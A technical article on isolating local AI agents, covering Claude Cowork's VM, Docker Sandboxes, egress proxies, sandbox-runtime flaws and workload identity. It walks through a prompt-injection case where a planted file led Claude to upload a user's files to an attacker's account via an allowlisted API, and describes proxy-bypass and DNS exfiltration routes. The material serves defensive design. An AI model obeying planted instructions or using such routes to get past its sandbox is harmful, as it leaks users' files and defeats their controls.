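Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, because most Cowork users cannot judge whether a shell command is safe. In the first version, the whole agent ran in the guest, including the loop that calls the model and chooses tools. The guest had access to the folder the user had selected and Claude's settings folder, but no other files on the host. Login credentials stayed in the host's keychain.

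Anthropic points out that this version of Cowork, unlike Claude Code, had no process outside the sandbox that could grant an exception. The virtual machine had six main isolation mechanisms. Two worked from outside the guest kernel and would have held even if the agent had gained administrator rights in the guest. The guest itself enforced the other four.

When the agent loop ran inside the virtual machine, Cowork stopped working altogether if the machine failed to start, and Claude could not help the user find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop to the host and left code execution in the virtual machine.

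It also moved local tool servers out of the guest. These programs give the agent extra tools, such as database access, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Inside the guest, they were hard to audit and tended to break when the virtual machine changed. Some could not run there at all because they needed to reach programs on the host.

| Part of Cowork | First version | After the redesign | What limits it now |
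|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop and file tools | Guest | Host | The application's own permission checks |
| Local tool servers | Guest | Host | Permission checks and the administrator's settings |
| Shell commands and code Claude writes | Guest | Guest | The hypervisor, with network and system-call filters |

The virtual machine still controls which files and network executed code can reach, so Anthropic says the change had little effect on security. This is correct for shell commands and generated code, but Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* lists file reads and writes, web requests and local tool servers among the work that now happens on the host. A flaw in the application's permission checks could therefore expose the host's files even if the hypervisor has no flaw. Anthropic has found that newly written components fail more often than hypervisors, so the change does reduce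 protection, though modestly.

The redesigned version fails safely, unlike Claude Code with its default settings. If the virtual machine is unavailable, shell commands return an error, but the file and web tools keep working.

Anthropic has since made Cowork sessions run in the cloud by default. Each session runs its generated code in a temporary sandbox, which disappears when the session ends, instead of on the user's computer. On the individual Pro and Max plans, only tasks that users started on their own device before 6 October 2026 still run there. A cloud session can use the desktop application to open files in folders the user has connected, but Anthropic's servers then process the contents, so more of the user's data leaves the computer than when sessions ran locally.

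### What a shared folder exposes

A hypervisor cannot protect files that the user has shared with the guest. In SideKernel, the agent can read, change or destroy anything in the project folder, which Prasakis lists as an accepted risk. Other products let the user narrow that access.

Cowork has three modes for a folder: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. The last mode protects against an agent deleting documents the user wanted while tidying up, although the agent can presumably still overwrite their contents.

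Docker Sandboxes has three different arrangements:

- **Direct mount** gives the agent the developer's real working folder, and its changes appear on the host at once.
- **Clone mode** gives the agent a read-only view of the project and a private copy to work on. The developer fetches the agent's changes through Git and decides whether to merge them.
- **Mountless mode** shares no project folder, and the agent works entirely on the guest's own disk.

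With a direct mount, the agent can get code to run on the host without escaping the virtual machine, by writing it into project files that the developer later runs. Build files contain commands that run during a build, and code editors can start tasks when someone opens a project. Git hooks, scripts that run when a developer commits or pushes changes, are harder to notice because they don't appear in Git's usual list of changes. Docker advises developers to treat the agent's changes like those of an untrusted contributor, and to review these files before committing, building or opening the project in an editor.

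Clone mode prevents such changes from reaching the host until the developer merges them, but it does not keep the project private. The read-only view includes files that Git ignores, where developers often keep passwords and access keys. Ghosh's Tracekit Box instead gives the guest a copy of the project without Git's records, ignored files and known types of credential file. When the job ends, a program outside the guest checks the agent's changes file by file before writing any of them to the real project. Changes to sensitive files need explicit consent. The drawback is that the developer cannot watch edits appear live.

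A symbolic link, which is a small file that points to another location, can also defeat a folder limit. If the software checks only where the link is, it may approve a link inside a permitted folder and then open a file outside that folder. Anthropic warns that a product like Cowork must therefore work out where a link leads before it checks the path. Docker Sandboxes does not follow symbolic links that lead outside the shared folder.

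Hard links are more difficult because a hard link is a second name for the same file and has no destination to check. Docker acknowledges that an agent with a direct mount can change an outside file through a hard link in the project, and that Docker's file-access policies do not stop this. Some package managers can create hard links to save disk space, so an agent working on one project might alter a package that other projects use. Clone mode blocks the change because the agent cannot write to the original folder.

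How much a user shares with a virtual machine can matter more than how strongly it is isolated. Apple's `container` tool, which reached version 1.0 in 2026, runs each container in its own virtual machine. Cloud Native Now's *Apple Ships Stable 1.0 of its Native Container Tool for macOS* quotes an observer who calls this the more defensible way to run untrusted work on Apple's processors. The same release added container machines, which are longer-lasting Linux environments that include the user's home directory automatically. An agent in a container machine would have its own kernel, but it would also have access to the developer's hidden settings files, where many tools keep credentials.

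### Ports, clipboards and local tools

A developer who asks an agent to build a website wants to open it in a browser on the host. The website runs in the guest, so something has to forward the port it listens on to the host. SideKernel detects newly opened ports and forwards them automatically, to an address that only programs on the same Mac can reach. Prasakis accepts the risk that a malicious agent could offer a harmful service this way. For example, a user could mistake a page from the guest for a trusted local tool. Docker Sandboxes makes the user forward each port with a command, which takes more effort but lets the user choose which ports to forward.

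Processes in a local Docker sandbox can also reach the host through its clipboard, where they can write text but cannot read text already there. Docker recommends checking the clipboard after running untrusted code, because someone might otherwise paste a command that the agent put there.

Docker Sandboxes, like Cowork, runs local tool servers on the host. According to Docker's *Architecture*, a tool server that comes as a container uses the host's Docker engine. If a server has a flaw or accepts dangerous requests, the agent may gain some of the host access that the separate Docker engine in the guest was meant to prevent. Docker can check tool calls as they pass through its gateway, but the hypervisor does not confine what the server does with them.

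A virtual machine also hides the agent's activity from endpoint detection, the security software that many companies install on staff laptops.

### Sandboxes that outlive their task

In the cloud, operators often delete a sandbox as soon as its task ends. An NVIDIA engineer quoted by Superuser describes the ideal as a short loop of starting, running and removing an agent, with nothing left for the next one to find. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes the system that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses to train agents, reports a median lifetime of 15.5 minutes in a sample of 10,000 microVMs. The longest-lived 1% ran for more than three hours.

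SideKernel starts a new microVM for every session, but its `save` command stores installed packages and settings in a personal image so that users don't have to reinstall their tools every day. Later microVMs start from that image. If the agent installs a tampered package before the user saves, the package comes back in every new session, including sessions for other projects.

Docker keeps a local sandbox, with its packages and the agent's history, until the user deletes it, while Docker's cloud sandboxes expire after a set time. The cloud does not guarantee a clean start, because Kubernetes can also keep an agent's storage between sessions. However, a cloud operator can set an expiry time for every user's sandboxes, while on a personal machine the user has to remember to delete old ones. The safest time to save an image is right after installing known tools, before the agent has read or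 run anything from outside.

### Start-up, memory and file access

The delay at start-up is small. In *Comparing Apple's New Container Runtime to Docker Desktop*, TechieTurtle42 measured 0.92 seconds to start a container with Apple's tool and 0.21 seconds with Docker Desktop. Apple's tool boots a new virtual machine for each container, while Docker Desktop's containers share one that is already running. After start-up, the two were within 3% of each other on processor speed, and Apple's tool moved data through memory about a third faster. This is one user's benchmark, but it suggests that a second kernel adds less than a second to the start of a session that may last for hours.

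Boot time and memory figures from the cloud do not always apply to local products. Firecracker, Amazon's microVM monitor, is known for booting in 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MB of extra memory. Docker does not use Firecracker and says only that its microVMs start in seconds.

Memory use is a more lasting problem. A guest kernel manages its memory as if it were a whole computer's, so it tends to keep memory it no longer needs. DeepSeek's engineers found that this limits how many microVMs they can fit on a server. On one production server, concurrent sandboxes peaked at 524 microVMs and 1,048 containers. A laptop runs only a few virtual machines, but they compete for memory with the user's browser, editor and perhaps a local model. Long gives the virtual machine for coding agents 64 GB of memory, which is more than many laptops have.

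File access usually slows down most, because requests for files in a shared folder have to travel to the host and back. On a Mac, reads through VirtioFS can run at less than half the speed of the disk. Docker reduces the delay by caching file reads on the host, and it warns users not to share network drives or cloud-synchronised folders. Files on the guest's own disk avoid this round trip, so clone mode can be faster as well as safer for large builds.

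Sharing files can also stop a development server from reloading pages automatically. In Prasakis's tests, none of the five tools notified programs in the guest when someone edited a shared file on the host, so a server that waits for such notices will miss the developer's edits.

### Access to the graphics processor

A fully local agent needs a graphics processor (GPU) to run its model at a useful speed, but many virtual machines cannot provide one. The emulated devices in a microVM are deliberately simple, while a GPU is complicated and its driver has extensive access to the hardware. Firecracker leaves out GPU support to keep its monitor small.

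The direct solution is passthrough, in which the host hands the whole GPU to the guest. According to Docker's *Enable NVIDIA GPU passthrough*, Docker's experimental support works only on Linux machines with Intel-type processors and an NVIDIA card that nothing else is using. Most laptops and workstations need their only GPU for the screen. *API Remoting for llama.cpp*, the summary of a talk at the 2026 FOSDEM conference, calls passthrough infeasible on Macs for the same reason.

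A guest can instead send its GPU requests to the host, which carries them out. Red Hat (2025) measured this approach on Macs with llama.cpp, a program for running language models. An earlier method that forwards general graphics commands had reached 75–80% of normal speed. A new method, which forwards only the operations llama.cpp needs, ran at close to full speed. Its slowest result was with a very small model, which produced text at about 95% of the normal rate.

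Red Hat says this breaches part of the virtual machine's isolation. The code that receives the guest's requests runs inside the monitor's own process on the host, so a malicious model that exploited a flaw in it would already be outside the virtual machine. The design limits the danger by letting the guest trigger only GPU programs that the host supplies, and the monitor runs with ordinary user rights. Red Hat still considers the design unsafe for several users to share.

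Some developers give up the second kernel to keep full access to the GPU. *Metal Sandbox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write and test programs for Apple's GPUs. Docker containers on a Mac could not reach the GPU, and macOS virtual machines offered only a virtual one. The researchers therefore ran the agents' commands directly on macOS, inside Apple's App Sandbox. Each agent can write to its own workspace but not to the user's home directory. The agents have full GPU access, but their code shares the host's kernel and GPU driver.

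A virtual machine can reach the GPU more easily on Windows. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) ran local models on an NVIDIA card from a container in WSL2, which is a virtual machine. But WSL2 alone does not confine an agent, because commands inside it can start Windows programs.

Long's workstation combines a virtual machine with a GPU in another way. It has a single NVIDIA card with 8 GB of memory, which also drives the screen. The agents run in a Linux virtual machine that has no access to the card, under accounts without administrator rights. To do machine-learning work, an agent sends a job over an encrypted connection to a separate container on the host. A queue in that container runs the jobs on the GPU.

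That container uses gVisor, which passes only an approved set of requests to NVIDIA's driver. Long calls this an imperfect way to reduce the risk of a driver exploit. Code in a GPU job is therefore less strongly isolated than the rest of the agent's code. But the hypervisor still isolates the agent's packages, web pages and everyday commands, and only jobs that need the GPU can send requests to the driver.

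A queue suits these jobs because they are often short. In one session that Wang and colleagues recorded, the GPU was busy for 44 seconds out of 31.6 minutes. Long's agents use a hosted model, so they need the GPU only for these jobs, whereas a fully local agent needs it whenever the model produces text.

For a fully local agent, the most practical setup on most machines is to run the model on the host and the agent in the virtual machine, with one connection between them. The model then runs at normal GPU speed, and the commands it generates still run under a separate kernel. However, the model server is outside the virtual machine and processes everything the agent reads, including text from attackers. It therefore needs its own sandbox, with no access to the user's files and no network connection except the one to the agent.

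## Network policy without a cluster network

Even an agent with its own kernel needs rules on egress, the traffic that leaves its environment. In a cluster, the platform team writes these rules and the network enforces them on every pod. A laptop has no cluster network, so the sandbox has to enforce the rules on the machine.

### How a cluster enforces egress

Pods reach each other and the outside world through a network plugin, which runs on each node, outside the pods. Kubernetes lets a pod connect anywhere until a network policy applies to it, so the policy in Podala Narasimha's architecture begins by denying all traffic in both directions. The plugin checks all of a pod's traffic, whichever program in the pod opens the connection. The team has to choose a plugin that supports network policies, because Kubernetes accepts a policy even if the installed plugin doesn't enforce it.

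The paper's policy for agent pods has three exceptions:

- **Name lookup:** the cluster's name service, on port 53.
- **Tools:** the gateway, on port 8080.
- **The model:** one Amazon host name, on port 443.

The first two destinations are inside the cluster, where the plugin can match them by label. The model is outside the cluster, and the IP address for its domain name changes over time. Standard Kubernetes network policies cannot match domain names. Some plugins, such as Cilium, can do so by reading DNS replies and allowing traffic only to the addresses that belong to a permitted name.

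Cloud providers differ in their support for name-based rules. According to Podala Narasimha, Google offers them on clusters that use its Dataplane V2 network layer, with at most 50 addresses per name. Microsoft sells them as an add-on, which may slow down above roughly 1,000 requests per second per pod. Amazon's own plugin does not support them, so a team on EKS has to install Cilium or force traffic through a proxy. An agent that calls a single model address is unlikely to reach Google's or Microsoft's limit.

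The DNS rule lets the pod look up any name. A lookup can reach a server run by the name's owner, so it can carry a small amount of data out of the cluster. The paper does not list this among its remaining risks.

### Removing the direct route and adding a proxy

A local sandbox replaces the network plugin with two parts. The operating system cuts off the program's direct connections, and a proxy outside the sandbox becomes its only way out. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes this arrangement in Claude Code. When a sandboxed command downloads a package, it goes through these steps:

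1. Claude Code starts the command with no direct route to the network.
2. The package manager asks the proxy to connect it to the package site.
3. The proxy compares the site's name with a list of allowed domains, which is empty until someone adds to it.
4. If the name is on the list, the proxy makes the connection. If not, Claude Code's permission mode determines what happens, which can include asking the user.

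Claude Code restricts network access with sandbox-runtime, an open-source package from Anthropic. According to Le Fil IA's *Découvrez sandbox-runtime d'Anthropic* (2026), it runs one proxy for web traffic and a SOCKS5 proxy for other connections. On Linux, each command runs in a private network namespace with no outside connection and reaches the proxies through Unix sockets. On macOS, a Seatbelt profile lets commands connect only to the proxies' ports.

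Programs can bypass a proxy unless direct connections are also blocked. Wiesen ran into this problem with OpenAI's first Windows sandbox for Codex, which could not use the Windows firewall because it was meant to avoid asking for administrator rights. Instead, the sandbox pointed the usual proxy settings at an address where nothing answered and put dummy versions of the SSH programs ahead of the real ones in the search path. Most development tools then failed to connect, but a program could still ignore the settings and open its own connection, as some harmless programs routinely do.

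Codex's current Windows sandbox uses two separate accounts, so the firewall can block all outgoing traffic from one and leave the other open without affecting the developer's own programs.

Codex has separate settings for network access and for the proxy, so it is easy to turn on only one. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands have no network access by default. If a user turns on access but leaves the proxy off, as it is by default, commands can connect anywhere. Turning on only the proxy does nothing. The allowlist takes effect only when both are on.

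Neither product applies these rules to everything the agent does. Claude Code's list of allowed domains does not limit its built-in web tool, and local tool servers run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. Codex's web search returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains, unless the user chooses live pages. Using the index reduces the agent's exposure to freshly planted instructions, though OpenAI still advises users not to trust the results.

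The local proxy is also easier to tamper with than a plugin on a cluster node. A sandboxed command cannot change it, but other software on the machine may be able to. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) reports that code running on a Windows host could lift Cowork's network limits. Anthropic does not consider this a security issue because the attacker must already be running code there.

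### Translating the cluster policy

A developer who applies Podala Narasimha's three exceptions on a laptop with Claude Code or Codex can leave the model's address off the allowlist. Both tools sandbox the commands they run but call the model from outside the sandbox, so the commands don't need that address. This is stricter on the commands than the cluster policy, but it doesn't restrict the agent's own program.

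The developer can cover the whole agent by starting it under sandbox-runtime, which confines any program and every process it starts. The allowlist then needs two names, one for the gateway and one for the model. The three exceptions translate as follows.

**Name lookup** needs no exception, because the proxy looks up each name itself. On Linux, the private network namespace has no route to a name server, which closes the gap in the cluster policy. macOS and Windows each have a system service that looks up names for other programs, and it may still answer a sandboxed program unless the sandbox blocks access to it.

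**The tool gateway** is the hardest part to reproduce. If a company runs one at a public address, a single allowlist entry is enough. If the gateway has a private address, Codex's proxy blocks it even when its name is on the list, so the user has to add its exact IP address. Many laptops have no gateway, and the agent starts its tool servers directly. Running the whole agent under sandbox-runtime also confines those servers, but a server that needs a site not yet allowed won't work until the developer allows that site for everything in the sandbox.

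The model endpoint becomes an ordinary allowlist entry. The cluster policy also specifies the port, but the domain rules OpenAI documents for Codex match only the host name.

The default refusal of everything else depends on the operating system:

| | Linux | macOS | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| What blocks direct connections | A private network namespace | A Seatbelt profile | Firewall rules for a separate account |
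| Administrator rights for set-up | Usually not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Whose localhost the program sees | Its own | The Mac's | The PC's |

Support is most uneven on Windows. The current version of sandbox-runtime has alpha support for Windows, which uses its own account and a barrier in the Windows Filtering Platform, on which the firewall is built. Claude Code still runs commands unsandboxed on native Windows. Codex has a fallback for users who cannot complete the administrator set-up, but OpenAI calls it weaker because it relies on settings in the command's environment instead of the firewall rule. MXC's shared policy format does not remove these differences.

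The cluster policy covers every pod with the agent label, including pods created later. A laptop has no equivalent, because the local policy covers only programs started inside the sandbox. If the developer installs a second agent and runs it outside the sandbox, that agent can connect to anything.

### Localhost, the local network and the VPN

Localhost is the address a machine uses to reach itself. In a pod, it reaches only the pod's own containers, but on a developer's laptop it may reach a test database with no password, a half-finished website, a local model server and the control ports of other applications. Many of these programs accept any request from the same machine because their developers assumed only the user could send one.

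On Linux, the private network namespace has its own localhost, so a sandboxed command cannot reach these services through localhost. On macOS and Windows, the command shares localhost with the user's other programs, and only the sandbox's rules stop it from connecting to them.

Those rules often interfere with ordinary work. For example, a test suite that starts a small web server needs permission to listen on a local port and then connect to it. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)* warns that in version 0.0.65 of Anthropic's package, the macOS setting for this also allows outgoing connections to localhost. A developer who turns it on to run one test therefore also lets the sandboxed process connect to the local database and any other service listening on localhost.

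Codex has a similar setting, off by default, which also affects the rest of the local network. According to notes on a September 2026 code change that Navigara reproduces, the setting permits direct connections to the host's localhost and skips the extra checks on private addresses, though the proxy's domain rules still apply. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the company turns this setting on for its own staff, under a policy that otherwise allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI evidently finds local access useful enough to allow, but a user with an unprotected database has reason to hesitate before copying that choice. Codex also accepts an exception for a single local address, which is safer when a command needs only one service.

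A home or office network contains routers, printers, storage drives and internal websites, some of which trust any device on the network. They usually have private addresses, which do not work on the public internet. Codex and Docker Sandboxes both block these addresses by default, and Docker Sandboxes also blocks localhost.

A proxy that applies such a block has to check which address a name resolves to, because an attacker can register a public name that points to a private address. Codex refuses even allowlisted names if they resolve to private addresses. The attacker could still change the address between the check and the connection. OpenAI says its check reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because full protection would require connecting to the exact address that Codex checked. The company advises users who expect this kind of attack to add a control at a lower level of the network.

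A VPN extends the agent's reach further, because it connects the laptop to the company's internal network. The proxy runs on the host, so its connections can use the VPN as the user's browser does. Blocking private addresses protects most internal services, but some companies give an internal service a public address and accept only connections through the VPN. The proxy cannot distinguish such a service from any other public site, so the agent can reach it under a rule that allows every public site, though not under a short allowlist.

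An office network can also enforce policy outside the user's control. *Securing Codex CLI* (2026) notes that some companies send all outgoing traffic through a gateway, and Codex can forward its own traffic to one. The gateway keeps working even if someone changes the laptop's settings. However, it normally handles the laptop's traffic as a whole, so it cannot easily apply stricter rules to the agent than to the user's browser. It also offers no protection when the laptop connects from home without the VPN.

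### How files left Cowork through an approved domain

The allowlist in Claude Cowork's virtual machine included Anthropic's API, because the product cannot work without it. An outside party reported to Anthropic that this entry alone could be used to leak a user's files.

The attack began with a malicious file in the folder the user had shared with Cowork. Hidden instructions in the file led Claude to read other files in the folder and upload them to Anthropic's file storage. The upload used a key the attacker had supplied, so the files went into the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the request through because its destination was on the allowlist, and did not check whose account the request was for.

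No part of the isolation broke, since the virtual machine exposed only the shared folder and the traffic went only to an approved address. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now describes it as a "capability grant" because approving its API also approved everything the API can do, including uploads to any customer's account.

To fix this, Anthropic added a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts and reads requests to the API. When Cowork starts a session, the virtual machine receives its own token. The new proxy passes only requests that carry this token, so it rejects requests with an attacker's key. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch content from elsewhere.

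The company could not make this check on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer's program. Only the virtual machine has the information about where the request started. However, an agent with administrator rights in the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy there, a risk that a check on the host would avoid.

The same problem affects any domain where outsiders can have accounts. If a developer allows GitHub so that an agent can download code, an agent that obtains a stranger's credentials can also upload to the stranger's repository. Claude Code's documentation warned about broad domains such as GitHub in October 2025, and Docker's *Policies* gives a similar warning. Docker's Balanced policy allows code hosts and package managers from the start because most coding work needs them. Its Locked Down policy requires the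 user to approve each one.

Some tools can restrict access more narrowly than by domain. Codex has a mode that allows only requests that read data, which blocks ordinary uploads even to approved sites. A read request can still carry some data in its URL, so this mode reduces leaks but doesn't eliminate them. A proxy has to decrypt encrypted traffic to apply such a rule, as Anthropic's new proxy does.

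The cluster policy has the same weakness because the Amazon host name in it serves every customer in that region, so the network plugin cannot distinguish one customer's account from another's. Cloud operators can buy controls for this. Podala Narasimha mentions a Google service that limits where data can go even when a request carries valid credentials. On a laptop, the agent's developer has to build the equivalent for each service, as Anthropic did for its own API.

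### Two flaws in Anthropic's sandbox runtime

Cowork's proxy applied its rule correctly, but the rule was too broad. Two other flaws caused Anthropic's sandbox-runtime package to apply a user's rules incorrectly.

The first flaw affected people who listed no allowed domains because they wanted no network access. The package did not properly enforce the network sandbox when the allowlist was empty, so traffic could be left unrestricted. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* credits an outside developer with the report and says version 0.0.16 fixed the flaw. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Claude Code's sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025 and the fix arrived on 26 November.

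INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw in *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) with a low severity score of 1.8 out of 10. That score understates the problem for anyone who relied on the empty list, because they didn't have the protection they had chosen.

The second flaw was in how the proxy checked host names. The proxy and the operating system could parse the same name differently, so the proxy could approve a connection to an allowed site while the operating system connected to a different site. Claude Code had this flaw from October 2025 until spring 2026.

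Sources differ by a few days on when the flaw was fixed. Aonan Guan, the researcher who reported it, says that Claude Code 2.1.90 fixed it in April 2026. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the fix appeared in sandbox-runtime's public code on 27 March and in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March. By Anthropic's dates, the flaw lasted a little over five months. By both accounts, version 2.1.90 has the fix.

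The larger dispute is about disclosure. Guan says Anthropic patched the flaw without mentioning it in the release notes or giving it a CVE, the public identifier security teams use to track a flaw. Anthropic replies that its team had found and fixed the problem before Guan's report arrived on 3 April, and it marked the report as a duplicate. The date of its public change supports this order of events.

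But the reply does not address Guan's complaint that users were not told. The first flaw received a CVE, but it was issued for sandbox-runtime, a package that Guan says most Claude Code users do not know exists. A company that searched for alerts about Claude Code could have missed both flaws. It would then have had no reason to check whether data had left its machines while the sandbox was faulty.

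### Rules for an agent that needs only its model server

A fully local agent can have a much shorter policy, because its model runs on the same machine. In *The Sandboxed Local Agent*, Winkler runs the open-source coding agent Qwen Code on a Mac inside nono, a sandboxing tool built on Seatbelt. Winkler chose nono over a virtual machine to save memory for the model. At first, the agent can connect only to a proxy port that leads to the model server.

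A policy of this kind needs five rules:

1. Refuse all outgoing connections, including those to localhost, the local network and the VPN.
2. Allow one exception, for the model server's exact address and port. An exception for the whole of localhost would open every other service on the machine.
3. Use the numeric address, so that the agent has no need to look up names, and block lookups. Winkler makes this block an optional extra step.
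4. Set the model server to accept connections only from the same machine, and give it no route to the internet.
5. Install packages before the agent starts. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex works this way, with a set-up phase that can use the network and an agent phase that is offline by default.

On Linux, the second rule needs a small forwarding program because the agent's localhost is separate from the host's. The fourth rule keeps the model server, which processes the same untrusted text as the agent, from becoming another way out.

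Some agents do not work properly under such a policy. Winkler suspected that Codex and Claude Code would lose some functions without internet access, even with a local model, which was one reason for choosing Qwen Code.

### Testing the policy

Reading a configuration file does not show whether the sandbox enforces it. Codex has a `codex sandbox` command that runs any program under its rules, and the macOS version can also record what it refuses. The following tests suit most local sandboxes:

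| Test from inside the sandbox | Expected result | If the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| Open an allowed site | Works | The allowlist or the proxy has a mistake |
| Open a public site that is not on the list | Fails | The allowlist is not in force |
| Connect to a public numeric address without the proxy | Fails | Programs can bypass the proxy |
| Look up a name that is not on the list | Fails | Lookups can carry data out |
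| Connect to a test server on the host's localhost | Fails | Other local services are probably exposed |
| Open the router's page, or an internal site with the VPN on | Fails | The agent can reach the local or company network |

The developer should also ask the agent to open an unlisted site with its built-in web tool, since that tool may follow different rules. Winkler's tests cover files, links, other processes, the clipboard and the screen as well as the network.

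The tests are worth repeating after every update or change of settings, and on each operating system a team uses. The second test would have exposed the empty-allowlist flaw in a minute. All six tests would have missed the host-name flaw, because triggering it required a specially constructed name that an ordinary test would not contain.

Logs can reveal some of what the tests miss. Docker Sandboxes records which hosts each sandbox contacted and which requests it blocked, so a user can find an unexpected destination or remove an allowlist entry that the agent never uses. The Cowork leak would not have stood out in such a log, because it would have appeared as another successful request to Anthropic.

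## Workload identity and credentials on a personal machine

An egress rule controls which services an agent can reach, but each service must still identify the sender of a request and determine what the sender may do. In Podala Narasimha's cluster, the platform gives each agent its own short-lived identity. On a laptop, an agent usually logs in with its user's credentials, so most services cannot distinguish the agent from the user.

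### How SPIFFE and SPIRE issue an identity

The Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) is an open standard that lets programs prove their identities to each other without sharing a password. Each program gets a name that looks like a web address, such as `spiffe://example.com/shop/planner`. The program proves its name by presenting a certificate, a signed file that links the name to a private cryptographic key.

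SPIRE is open-source software that issues these certificates. It has a central server and a helper program on each machine. (The SPIFFE project calls the helper an agent, although it has nothing to do with AI.) An administrator first registers each program that should have an identity and lists the properties that identify it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes what happens next on a virtual machine rented from Amazon:

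1. The helper starts and gets a document from Amazon that identifies the machine.
2. It sends the document to the SPIRE server, which asks Amazon whether the document is valid. This step is node attestation.
3. The server gives the helper a certificate of its own and a list of the programs it may serve. The helper obtains certificates for those programs in advance.
4. A program on the machine asks the helper for its identity through a local socket. It doesn't need a password to do so.
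5. The helper asks the kernel which process is calling and looks up that process's properties, such as its user account or Kubernetes service account. This step is workload attestation.
6. If the properties match a registered program, the helper hands over that program's certificate.

The certificates expire quickly, so a stolen one soon becomes useless, and developers have no long-lived password to leave in a configuration file. In the demonstration that accompanies Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026), the certificates last an hour and renew automatically.

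The SPIRE server helps to check the machine, but only the helper inspects the calling process, so the server has to rely on the helper's report. This is reasonable in a cluster, where the platform team installs the helper and ordinary pods cannot alter it.

### What a laptop can prove

SPIRE can also run on machines outside the cloud, but the evidence is different:

| What SPIRE needs to know | Evidence in a cluster | Evidence on a laptop |
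|---|---|---|
| Which machine is this? | A document from the cloud provider, or a token from Kubernetes | A key in a security chip, a certificate from device management, or a one-time code |
| Which program is calling? | Its service account, Kubernetes namespace or container image | Its user account, and the path or hash of its program file |
| Who controls the helper? | The platform team | Anyone with administrator rights, often the user |

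A security chip provides the strongest proof of a machine's identity. Many laptops have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which can use a private key without revealing it to other software. A helper that can use the key must be running on that laptop or have access to its chip. Macs have a comparable component, the Secure Enclave, but the SPIFFE project's examples cover TPMs and hardware security modules, so a company with Macs may have to write a plug-in or choose another kind of proof.

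One alternative is a certificate that the company's device management tools install on each staff laptop. This is weaker if the private key is in an ordinary file, because an administrator of the laptop could copy the certificate and key to another machine. SPIRE can also use a join token, a code that the server generates and the helper can use only once. It shows only that the person who set up the helper had the code.

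Proving which program is calling is harder. A path identifies a program only if untrusted software cannot replace the file there. A hash, a fingerprint of the file's contents, detects a replacement but also changes with every update, so somebody has to register each new version. Many agents are scripts that run inside a general-purpose program such as Python or Node.js, and the hash then identifies that program rather than the script.

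Anyone with administrator rights can also replace the helper. The chip would still correctly identify the laptop, and the server would accept the replacement's false reports. A company can reduce this risk by withholding administrator rights from its staff. On a laptop that no organisation manages, the user could run a private SPIRE server, but the operators of outside services would have little reason to trust it.

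### When an agent and its user share an account

Suppose Alice, a developer, has SPIRE's helper installed on her work laptop. Her company has registered Git, the version-control program, to receive an identity when it runs under her account. Alice uses Git to send a change to the company's server in the morning, and her coding agent does the same in the afternoon.

Alice types one command on her laptop, and a model chooses another. The helper checks the security chip, user account, path and hash for each. These are the same for both commands and don't show who chose them, so the helper issues a certificate with the same name each time. The server's log shows two changes from Alice's laptop.

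The company could register the agent's own program as well. The agent would then have a separate identity when it contacts a service directly, but not when it runs Git, which Alice also uses. Programs running under the same account can usually read the same files, so the agent might find Alice's credentials and use those instead.

Most local agents probably run under the user's own account. In the survey behind SideKernel, Prasakis found that 26 of 68 people who used coding agents were running them in an isolated environment, while 35 had never done so. The survey was informal, and a third of these users worked in security, so Prasakis expects the true share who isolate their agents to be lower. Shared-kernel sandboxes don't necessarily separate the agent from the user's account either. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, limits what a command can do but still runs it under that account.

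The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) objects to this arrangement because it undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action so that they cannot later deny it. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* warns that an agent with a local user's account can impersonate that user and gains all of the user's access. The company may then blame Alice for something the agent did without her knowledge, or Alice could blame the agent for something she did herself.

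Separating the agent from the user gives the helper something to check:

| How the agent runs | What distinguishes it from the user | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Under the user's account | Only the path or hash of its own program | The tools it starts look like the user's |
| Under a separate account | A different user ID | It may still have permission to read the user's credentials |
| In a container | The container's image and labels | With access to Docker's control socket, it could start a container that has another identity |
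| In a virtual machine | The virtual machine as a whole | A helper on the host cannot inspect processes in the guest |

A separate account is the simplest of these changes, but its value depends on file permissions. OpenAI's Windows sandbox for Codex already runs commands under separate accounts, but those accounts can read most of the files the developer can. A helper could distinguish the agent's commands from Alice's, but the agent could still read any of Alice's keys that the sandbox doesn't block.

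Virtual machines need a different design, because the host's kernel cannot identify which guest process is calling the helper. Edera, a company that sells isolation for containers, puts a SPIRE helper inside each of its isolated zones. According to Edera's *Workload identity with SPIFFE and SPIRE*, the helper proves its zone's identity through the hypervisor. Programs in the zone get no identity unless the operator grants one when starting them.

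A local virtual machine could use the same design, but tools such as Docker Sandboxes give the agent administrator rights in the guest. The agent could therefore tamper with a helper there and claim any identity available to that guest. It is safer to give the whole virtual machine one identity and run only the agent in it.

### Why attestation does not cover the agent's instructions

Even perfect attestation would show only which machine and program made a request. Suppose Alice's agent has its own account and certificate, and it reads a project file where an attacker has hidden instructions. The agent's program file, account and laptop stay the same, so its certificate remains valid while it carries out the attacker's instructions.

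Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* that ordinary attestation of a protected virtual machine covers a single disk image, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its model, prompts and tools. Their system, Omega, fingerprints each component and combines the fingerprints into one identity, so a customer can check which model and prompts a cloud agent is using without trusting the cloud operator.

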